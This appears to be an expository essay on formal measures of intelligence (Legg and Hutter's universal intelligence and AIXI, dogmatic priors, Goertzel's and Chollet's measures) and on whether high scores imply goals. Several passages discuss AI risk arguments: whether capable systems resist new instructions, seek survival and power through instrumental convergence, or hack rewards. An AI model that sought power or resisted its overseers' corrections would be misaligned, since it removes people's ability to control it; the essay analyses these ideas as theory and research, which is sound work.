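# Formal Measures of Intelligence and What They Imply About Goals

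## The question and the concepts needed to ask it

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical rule for scoring any system that takes in information and acts on it, such as an animal, a person or a computer program. An IQ score only compares a person with other people, which is little help with machines, so researchers have looked for measures that do not depend on a human comparison group. Several of these draw on algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still describe a given object. Some are based on the reward a system earns across many settings, and others on how little practice it needs to master a new task or how well it predicts what comes next.

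Researchers disagree about whether a system with a high score would also have goals of its own. François Chollet, who devised one of the measures, said in a 2024 podcast interview with Sean Carroll, *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, that the ability to find a path through new situations does not entail having goals. Others hold that a system able to learn and do almost anything must act as if it wanted something. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of this view when he opened the online discussion *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He wrote that it would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise" for an AI to start succeeding at long, difficult tasks without also showing more wanting. By wanting he meant behaviour that keeps turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way.

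A high score on a given measure may imply that the system has coherent goals, meaning roughly that one consistent set of preferences accounts for its choices. It may imply instrumental convergence, meaning that the system will seek survival, resources, knowledge and other things useful for almost any goal. Or it may imply neither. The implication can also be strong or weak. A proof could show that no high-scoring system lacks goals, while an argument from the way engineers train their systems could show only that few do. The title of Soares's post uses the word "correlates", which is much weaker than "contradiction".

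The answer may well differ from measure to measure, because people use "intelligence" for more than one thing. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Eric Drexler writes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do. A person can have one ability without the other, since someone with anterograde amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new.

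### Policies, environments and utility functions

A policy is a rule that gives a system's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history of what it has seen and done. The environment is whatever responds to those actions with observations and, in some frameworks, rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates both with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads (0, 1 or 2) before the coins settle. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The actions are the guesses, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

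With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess 1" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and no policy does better. Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in 18%, so a player who keeps count will soon switch to guessing 2. That player and one who always guesses 1 have different policies even if they only play with fair coins and make the same guesses, because a policy also covers histories that never happen.

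A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history, with higher numbers for those more preferred. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If a player's utility is the money won, "always guess 1" has an expected utility of 0.5 a round with fair coins. But a player could instead assign 1 to every round in which he says "two" and 0 to every other round, which makes saying "two" best however the coins fall. A utility function over histories can reward how things turn out, such as the money won, or the player's own conduct, such as saying "two".

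### Program length and the universal prior

The measures also need a way to say how simple a thing is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. In symbols,

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the reference machine and p ranges over its programs. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros. The string is enormous, but a short program prints it: a loop, plus the number one trillion, which takes 40 binary digits to write. A trillion coin tosses recorded as zeros and ones almost certainly have no such program, and the best anyone can do is more or less to copy them out. A count of the programs shows why. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand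 can shrink by more than ten bits.

Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter. Let q be the interpreter that makes a second machine imitate the first. Every program for the first machine then works on the second with q put in front of it, so moving to the second machine adds at most the length of q to K(x). An interpreter of a few thousand bits is negligible for a string of a trillion random bits, but it can be much longer than the shortest program for a twenty-bit string. It is also possible to design a machine on which any one chosen string has a very short program. Legg and Hutter hold that the constant is small for reasonable machines, which leaves open what makes a machine reasonable.

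No algorithm computes K. Finding the shortest program would require running all the shorter candidates, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. People can only approximate K, for instance with file-compression software, which gives an upper limit on its value.

The universal prior turns these lengths into probabilities. Each computable hypothesis h gets a weight of about 2^(−K(h)), so every additional bit of program halves the weight. (No valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, the rule 2k fits the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 10 as the next number, but Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits and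 gives 58. If the polynomial needed a program 20 bits longer, it would start with about a millionth of the weight of 2k. Since both rules fit the first four numbers, seeing those numbers would not change this ratio.

A preference for simplicity can lead to a bad outcome. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says "yes", but a "yes" in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knows by then. They want a measure to credit choices that should succeed on average, even when a lucky guess would have turned out better.

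### Where a goal may sit

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nearly two decades later, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence in almost the same words, but argues against any single linear scale for it. Neither definition specifies whose goals these are. A goal may be what the evaluator's scoring rule rewards, what someone instructs the system to do, or something the system itself aims at.

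A scoring rule can be applied to something whether or not that thing is trying to score well. An evaluator who ranks players of the coin game by dollars won can rank a player who wants money, a player who says "one" out of habit, and a machine with a single button marked 1. If the coins are fair, all three have the same expected winnings. Similarly, natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, yet it produced human beings, who use contraception.

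In the discussion of Soares's post, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, imagined asking a system which action would bring about the most X, and then asking it the same about Y. If it answers both questions well, it may have pursued X only because it was asked about X. When an AI wants things only in this sense, he wrote, "you can control what it wants by giving it a different prompt". Another participant distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one.

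If a goal is in the system itself, the system keeps working towards it when the scoring rule and the instruction change, if necessary against both. Arguments about danger from AI are mostly about goals of this kind, since the people in charge can rewrite the scoring rule and the instruction. Christiano objected that Soares's argument shifted between the meanings of "goal": an AI working on a long task is, almost by definition, pursuing that task, but it does not follow that the AI will resist a test or a new instruction.

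Whether a system has goals depends largely on where one draws its boundary. A calculator has no preferences about the world outside it, but an engineer can build it into a machine that does. A participant in the same discussion argued that, similarly, software that repeatedly prompts a goalless language model for the next step towards a goal is, as a whole, a system with a goal. The participant expected engineers to keep giving such systems more freedom to act, because that makes them better at hard problems.

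Legg and Hutter had to decide where to put the goal when they designed their measure. Building it into the agent would limit each agent to one goal, and stating it in words would require more language ability than even a dog has. So they borrowed the idea of a reward signal from animal training. The signal indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Every agent in their framework has the same goal in the narrow sense of collecting reward, but the goal varies in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns reward and the evaluator chooses the environment. They conceded that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but thought that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This is a good reason for a tester to measure agents against a goal, but a weaker reason to think that an agent that passes the test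 has one.

### Why "maximises some utility function" is empty

If having a goal means maximising some utility function, and any function is allowed, then every policy has a goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a one-line proof. For any environment and any policy, let the reward be 0 for each action that the policy might take in the current state and −1 for every other action. The policy always scores 0 and no policy can score higher, so it is optimal. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy. The proof covers policies that depend only on the current state, but it extends to policies that depend on the whole history if the history is treated as the state.

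Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. The creature maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does. AI Impacts (2021), the research group that published her essay, makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

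Functions like these only restate the behaviour in numbers. An observer must already know every twitch of the twitching creature to write one down, and the function doesn't help predict the next twitch. In contrast, someone who believes that a player of the coin game wants money can predict that the player will switch to guessing 2 once it becomes clear that the coins favour heads, and will be wrong if the player does not.

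Some restriction is therefore necessary. One could admit only utility functions over outcomes, not over the system's own conduct, or require a single function to fit the behaviour in many altered settings. One could also admit only functions much simpler than the behaviour they explain, perhaps using program length to measure simplicity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows a limit to this last approach. A person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they plan, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. Watching the player at many other tasks might not settle the matter, and according to the paper, neither does a prior in favour of simple combinations. An assistant who guesses wrong can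 serve the person's real preferences almost arbitrarily badly. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires some assumption about how competently the system pursues it.

### Coherence and instrumental convergence

Preferences or choices are coherent if they satisfy axioms that let a single utility function represent them. One such axiom, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefer apples to cherries. The usual argument for coherence is that a trader whose preferences run in a circle will pay for a series of swaps that leaves him with what he started with. But coherence rules out very little until we specify what the preferences are about.

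Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and knowledge. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to collect stamps could both use money. The essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals from the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue power.

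Having a goal is also distinct from seeking power. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats the pursuit of power and resources as a consequence of having a goal rather than its defining feature, because power and resources are useful for a wide variety of goals. But having a goal need not lead to seeking power. A program whose only aim is to win the current game of chess and then switch itself off has a coherent goal, but no use for survival after the last move.

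## Intelligence as reward earned across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. They named the result universal intelligence and wrote it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ under the universal prior. The goals in the informal definition enter the formula through the rewards that V totals.

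The cap on total reward determines how much future rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900. The usual way to compare them is to shrink later rewards by a constant factor per round. With a factor of 0.95, rewards more than about 20 rounds ahead hardly matter. Legg and Hutter rejected this method because any constant factor sets a horizon that is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Capping total reward instead lets each environment determine how its rewards are spread over time.

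Only computable environments count, because nobody could run the others as a test. That still leaves infinitely many, including some that involve chance, since a short program can give the odds of future coin tosses even though no program can list the results. The weights favour simple environments, which are not always easy ones. An environment that produces many intricate observations but gives full reward whatever the agent does is as easy as any, yet it carries little weight because its program is long. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they wanted agents that apply Occam's razor to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

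The formula measures success only by reward. If a system can be intelligent without an objective, as Legg and Hutter conceded, its Υ score would still depend only on the reward it happened to collect.

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter checked the formula against a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even simple regularities. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, also scores very low because it plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is one environment with a small weight. Deep Blue scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation, takes the action that looks best 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random.

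The crude learner fails in an environment that gives reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate "up" and "down", but an agent can learn this only if its table includes its own last action. Adding a longer history to the table fixes this and raises the score.

Planning ahead begins to earn more reward in a game with a playground slide. In round k, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for a reward of 0. After climbing, it always slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + …, for a total of 1/16. An agent that climbs in odd rounds and slides in even ones collects 1/4 + 1/16 + …, for a total of 1/3, more than five times as much. The table-keeping agents maximise only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action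 sends them up. An agent that maximises the sum of its next two estimated rewards will climb.

At the top is AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and from which the measure derives. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weighted by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works out all the ways the future could unfold and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. One can also describe this as acting in a single averaged environment,

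ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ,

in which each μ contributes in proportion to its weight. Expected reward averages in the same way, so Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture, which makes it the policy with the highest possible Υ. AIXI's place at the top is therefore true by construction. It is also out of reach, because no program can compute AIXI's actions.

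In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still use Υ as the formal background for discussing superintelligence. They point out that AIXI earns the most reward on the weighted average across environments but not in every environment, so a specialised system may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method together, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would fall on the scale, because much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses.

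### What a high score requires

An agent cannot score well if it ignores reward. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical test in which every environment comes in two versions, one with the sign of the rewards reversed. A policy that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both versions, so its gains and losses cancel and it scores zero on average, the same as an agent that acts at random. To score high, an agent must also sometimes give up immediate reward for later reward, as in the slide example. An agent that does both behaves, at least during the test, much as if collecting reward were its goal.

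However, the score depends only on behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter answered that they "simply do not care" whether a high-scoring agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, because it can solve a huge range of problems either way.

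Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent following a finite table can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Their version of the measure discounts future rewards and scales the total between 0 and 1. The table lists AIXI's action for every possible history up to some round, after which the agent repeats one arbitrary action forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after round 90 make up less than 1% of the total, so an agent with a 90-round table scores less than 0.01 below AIXI. If the agent receives one of two signals each round, the table needs about 10^27 entries. The proof shows that such a table exists but does not show that anyone could fill it in.

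The table and AIXI act identically for 90 rounds, so anyone who says AIXI pursues reward because of how it behaves must say the same of the table for that period. In round 91 the table stops responding to anything, but the score hardly changes. Finding out whether a system weighs up means to an end, or would keep pursuing reward later, requires looking inside it or testing it for longer. Agents that compute their actions can also work differently from AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes a universal agent that predicts the total reward to come, rounded to a fixed number of levels, without an explicit model of its environment.

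### How the reference machine can reverse the ranking

The weights in Υ depend on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the relative scores of two agents. This can happen with only three environments. In an invented example, a learner does reasonably well in all three, while a fixed policy happens to suit environment A and does badly in the others.

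| Environment | Learner's reward | Fixed policy's reward | Complexity (weight) on machine 1 | Complexity (weight) on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 bits (1/4) | 1 bit (1/2) |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 bits (1/8) | 4 bits (1/16) |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 bits (1/32) | 6 bits (1/64) |

On machine 1 the learner scores 0.6/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.291, and the fixed policy scores 0.253. On machine 2 the learner scores 0.370 and the fixed policy 0.464, so the order reverses even though no environment's complexity changes by more than one bit. This is consistent with the theorem that changing the machine alters K by at most a constant. Because K appears in the exponent of the weights, a one-bit change doubles or halves an environment's weight.

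Leike and Hutter proved that a badly chosen reference machine can do much more damage than this. For any computable policy π, even a foolish one, there is an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, reward drops to zero and stays there. This environment belongs to the class, so some reference machine gives it a very short program and therefore a very large weight. Leike and Hutter call the result a dogmatic prior.

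Suppose the prior gives this trap ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so that AIXI assigns it a probability of 10/11. As long as AIXI follows π, the trap and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so AIXI's observations can't change that probability. Departing from π earns nothing if the trap is real and at most 1 if it is not, so its expected reward is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI will therefore follow π as long as π's expected reward is above 0.1, even when another policy would earn close to 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and the dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

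An AIXI built around one reference machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it comes arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. If the agent has a finite lifetime, there is also a machine on which all policies score the same. That machine scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, each equally likely, so the agent's choices make no difference. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from acting at all.

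Pure prediction is much less vulnerable to a bad prior. A predictor receives the next observation whether or not its forecast was right, so evidence eventually outweighs the prior, and changing the machine adds only a bounded number of errors. An agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so although AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, it may never learn what it would have earned by acting differently.

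These results bear on whether a high score implies a goal. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior still maximises expected reward, and it does nothing, or predicts badly, because of what it expects to happen if it acts differently. Someone who can choose the prior can present any computable policy as a nearly perfect pursuit of reward, just as someone who can choose the utility function can present any policy as optimal. We can infer something about an agent's behaviour from a high Υ only once the reference machine is fixed.

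### Natural machines and narrower classes

The obvious remedy is to allow only natural reference machines. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity, and expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require that it and some standard machine be able to imitate each other with short programs, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement also doesn't clearly exclude their own examples. A machine with the dogmatic prior just described needs only about four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to include a description of π, which is short if π is "do nothing". Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to settle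 the matter by averaging over all machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but the average he needed does not exist.

Legg and Veness tested the idea by generating random programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and using each program as an environment. In trials of 100,000 rounds, their agents scored in the expected order, from random action at the bottom, through several standard learning algorithms, to MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI, at the top. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did worse relative to the others because it learned slowly. The results stayed much the same when they changed how many different symbols the machine's tape could hold, or reversed the order in which programs wrote the observation and the reward. This is encouraging for ranking ordinary learning algorithms. But all the variants were similar versions of one machine, as Legg and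 Veness acknowledged, and nobody had designed the agents to exploit it.

People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal one as a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it, and argues that the choice of machine then matters little. The argument concerns prediction, where a bad prior does less harm, but even there the constants can be large. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the normalised weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. Agreement would make published scores comparable, but it would not show that the agreed weights suit the world where an agent has to act.

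Another approach is to narrow the class of environments. If an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a bad prior does less lasting damage. Leike and Hutter note that in one such class, ergodic Markov decision processes, an agent like AIXI eventually acts optimally if it looks further and further ahead. This is a substantial restriction, because real environments contain cliffs, poisons and other hazards from which an agent may not recover. Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest", or giving such tasks more weight. They warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, and that any restriction introduces strong assumptions. They also concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

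One can instead change the agent so that it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration alleviates the problem of bad priors, for example if the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that has to take actions it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't fix the measure itself. AIXI has the highest Υ by definition, so an agent that explores more than AIXI cannot score higher, even if it would do better in the real world.

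### Weighting goals as well as environments

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, gave up the search for a neutral weighting. His measure, pragmatic general intelligence, scores an agent relative to two distributions that the evaluator supplies. One, ν, gives the weight of each environment μ, and the other, γ, gives the weight of each goal g within that environment. Leaving aside the period over which the evaluator judges each goal, the score is

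Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(π, μ, g),

where the sum runs over environments and goals, and V is now the agent's performance at goal g in environment μ. An evaluator could, for instance, give hospitals a high weight, and within a hospital count diagnosing patients for more than winning at cards.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the goal is part of the environment's program. A goal that takes many bits to describe, as most human goals presumably do, makes that program longer and so gets less weight. Goertzel's version lets evaluators give a complicated goal as much weight as they think it deserves. His survey *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents the measure as a slight generalisation of Legg and Hutter's that allows more kinds of prior. The measure still depends on a prior, but the choice is now explicit, so people can debate how much weight an environment such as a hospital should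 get.

The goals still come from the evaluator. An agent with a high score can serve many goals, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each, but it may have no goal of its own, or one that was never tested. A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, also divides performance by the computation used. If storage counts as a resource, this would penalise a gigantic look-up table. Legg and Hutter had argued against building efficiency into the definition, because nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

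### AIXI with other utility functions

In its original form, AIXI can only maximise a reward that comes from outside, though it is sometimes treated as a model of any rational agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, so environments need not produce rewards. One of their motives was safety, since a reward maximiser might seek power no matter what its makers reward, and they thought designers might prefer to specify a utility function themselves.

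The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in round t is worth 1 − 1/t, so a press is worth 0.9 in round 10 and 0.99 in round 100. Waiting one more round is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter proved that an optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous.

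Wyeth and Hutter also had to deal with hypotheses in AIXI's prior that stop making predictions partway through, since no algorithm can remove them all. A history that breaks off still has a total reward, but a utility function on infinite histories is undefined for it. One option is to interpret the break as the agent's death and assign a utility to the shortened history. They explore another option, which treats the break as ignorance about what comes next and values the history by its worst possible continuation. If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst continuation adds no reward, and the rule gives the same values as ordinary AIXI. They leave open whether such pessimism is justified.

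Continuity does not exclude trivial utility functions that restate behaviour. For any policy, we can define a utility function under which a history's utility starts at 1 and falls by 2^(−t) for every round t in which the agent's action differs from the policy's. This function is continuous, and the policy is optimal for it.

An agent whose utility function is separate from its reward can be an ideal planner and still have a low Υ. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau has proposed knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprise for its own sake. If such an agent finds a lever that reliably gives reward, it will pull the lever only until it can predict exactly what will happen, then move on to something else. The agent has a definite goal and may be as good as AIXI at working out the consequences of its actions, but its Υ is low because Υ counts only reward, and the agent gives up reward when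 it leaves the lever.

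## Intelligence as efficient learning, with the goal left to the task

Universal intelligence measures the reward an agent earns, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A table with AIXI's actions written into it scores almost as well as AIXI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned many other things, but a chess program may play well only because its programmers understood chess.

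Chollet therefore measures how efficiently a system learns, which can change the verdict on a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under a definition based on performance but not under one based on acquiring skills.

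### Tasks, learners and skill programs

In Chollet's formalism, a task consists of a current state and three functions, which generate situations, score responses and update the state after each response. Suppose the task is to filter email. Each situation is a message, and the possible responses are "deliver" and "discard". The scoring function gives one point for delivering a genuine message or discarding spam, and zero otherwise. It also returns feedback, which may reveal all, part or none of the score.

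Chollet defines an intelligent system as a learner that generates skill programs, which take in a situation and return a response. In this case the skill program is an email filter, and the filter sorts the messages rather than the learner. A skill program can have a working memory, so it can handle a long series of connected situations with no further help from the learner. In Chollet's example of an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, the algorithm is the intelligent system, and a trained network that plays one particular game is a skill program.

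The training phase repeats these steps:

1. The task generates a situation, such as a new message.
2. The learner generates a skill program without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds.
4. The scoring function returns a score and feedback.
5. The learner updates its own state in light of the situation, the response and the feedback, and the task updates its state too.

When the task stops generating situations, the learner generates a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program responds to a new series of situations without the learner's help. The program's skill, which is distinct from the learner's intelligence, is its average total score over all the evaluations that the task could produce.

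Chollet separates the two phases only for measurement. He notes that outside the formalism, the whole system keeps adapting while it works, and he would represent this as more training with blank feedback. His learner also begins each task with only its built-in knowledge, though he says one could extend the definitions to lifelong learning.

### Difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet's measure uses three ratios of program lengths. Each relies on conditional complexity, K(a | b), the length of the shortest program that produces a from input b. (Chollet writes H for K.) Let S be the shortest skill program that meets the evaluator's performance threshold on the task. Let R be the shortest program that gets the best possible score on the training situations, and let L be the learner before training.

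Generalization difficulty indicates how far a good solution goes beyond the simplest one that fits the training:

D = K(S | R, L) / K(S).

Chollet describes this in words as the fraction of S that R and L explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. Only the formula is consistent with his remark that a task has no difficulty if the simplest program that is perfect in training also does well enough in evaluation. He also gives a simpler version without L. Including L prevents a system from getting credit for handling surprises that its developers prepared it for.

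One of Chollet's examples shows how the simplest solution can fail. A learner has to label points on a line, and in training it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if x is greater than 0". This rule fails in evaluation on the point −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15, but that program is longer. Chollet concludes that a program must be longer than the simplest solution to be ready for an uncertain future. He adds that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest behaviour that would have maximised their past rewards, such as candy, would not be well educated.

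Priors are the fraction of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies:

P = [K(S) − K(S | L)] / K(S).

Only relevant knowledge counts. An email learner that also contains a complete dictionary of birdsong pays almost nothing for it.

Experience measures the relevant and new information that the learner receives during training. If L_t is the learner at step t and d_t is the data it receives there, then

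E = (1 / K(S)) Σ [K(S | L_t) − K(S | L_t, d_t)],

where the sum runs over the training steps. Each term is the number of bits by which the data could reduce the uncertainty about S if the learner made perfect use of it. A learner that misses the information will find the same data informative again next time, and the formula counts it again. Chollet compares a fast learner that absorbs what it needs in ten steps with a slow one that needs a hundred steps of the same training. The last ninety steps add nothing to the fast learner's experience, because they contain nothing new to it.

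### Two learners on one task

The contribution of one task to the score is roughly skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. The full formula is

I = Avg [ω θ Σ p(C) D / (P + E)].

The average runs over the tasks in some chosen scope. For each task, θ is the skill threshold and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a possible curriculum, or course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula after which the learner reaches the threshold, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses about half its score. Chollet also gives a version for the highest skill a learner can reach, but he finds the threshold version more useful in most cases.

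Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shortest good filter for the email task is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge, so P is 0.2. Each learner's initial state and the simplest program that fits the training messages together leave 400 bits of the good filter unexplained, so D is 0.4. The training messages contain 400 bits of new and relevant information. The fast learner absorbs this the first time, so its experience is 0.4. The slow learner gets nothing from it the first time and has to receive all of it again, so its experience is 0.8. Both learners can succeed with any filter that reaches the threshold, even if it isn't the shortest.

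If skill and task value are both set to 1 and success is certain, the slow learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.40 and the fast one scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67. Their filters may be equally good, and if so, testing only the filters would show no difference between the learners.

A system that starts with the finished filter scores close to zero, because its priors are nearly 1 and almost nothing is left to generalize. So do Ned Block's enormous look-up table and a conventional chess engine, which Chollet told Carroll has zero intelligence. Deep Blue gets a low Υ because it can do only one thing, but under Chollet's measure it would still score low if its programmers had added a thousand other games in the same way.

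Like Υ, the measure depends on the reference machine. In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) considers a task with 1 bit unexplained out of 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. On another machine that makes every complexity a million bits larger, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1.

This affects comparisons between tasks more than comparisons between the two email learners. K(S) is in the denominator of all three ratios, so it cancels, and the scores are 400 / 1,000 and 400 / 600. On Gurevich's machine, the 400 unexplained bits become 1,000,400. Priors and experience are differences between complexities, so they stay the same in bits. The scores rise to about 1,000 and 1,667, and the fast learner leads by the same ratio. But every task now has about a million unexplained bits, so a task that needs hardly any generalization counts about as much as one that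 needs a lot. As with Υ, a machine that changes complexities unevenly could reverse the order of two learners.

The score is also uncomputable, because K is. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of K. He doubts that the mathematics matters much to Chollet's approach, and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. He sees the mathematics as a source of motivation and inspiration.

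In practice, Chollet controls priors and experience instead of measuring them. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and the test-taker has to construct the output grid for a new input. The evaluation puzzles are meant to be new to both the test-taker and its developers, and to require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved. The test-taker gets no instructions and has to infer the goal of each puzzle from the examples, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or picking the shape that appears most often.

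### Reversing the scoring function

Suppose that the scoring function in the email task gives a point for each spam message delivered and each genuine message discarded. The best filter for this task is the old one with its answers swapped. Swapping the answers adds only a few bits, so the complexities in the formula hardly change. If a learner treats the two responses alike, the reversed feedback will lead it to generate the reversed filter. If the evaluator also gives the two tasks the same value, the fast learner will score about 0.67 on both.

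The same learner, with the same level of intelligence, has therefore produced one filter that keeps an inbox clean and another that fills it with spam. We can't predict from its intelligence score alone which filter it will generate next, because the task's scoring function determines that.

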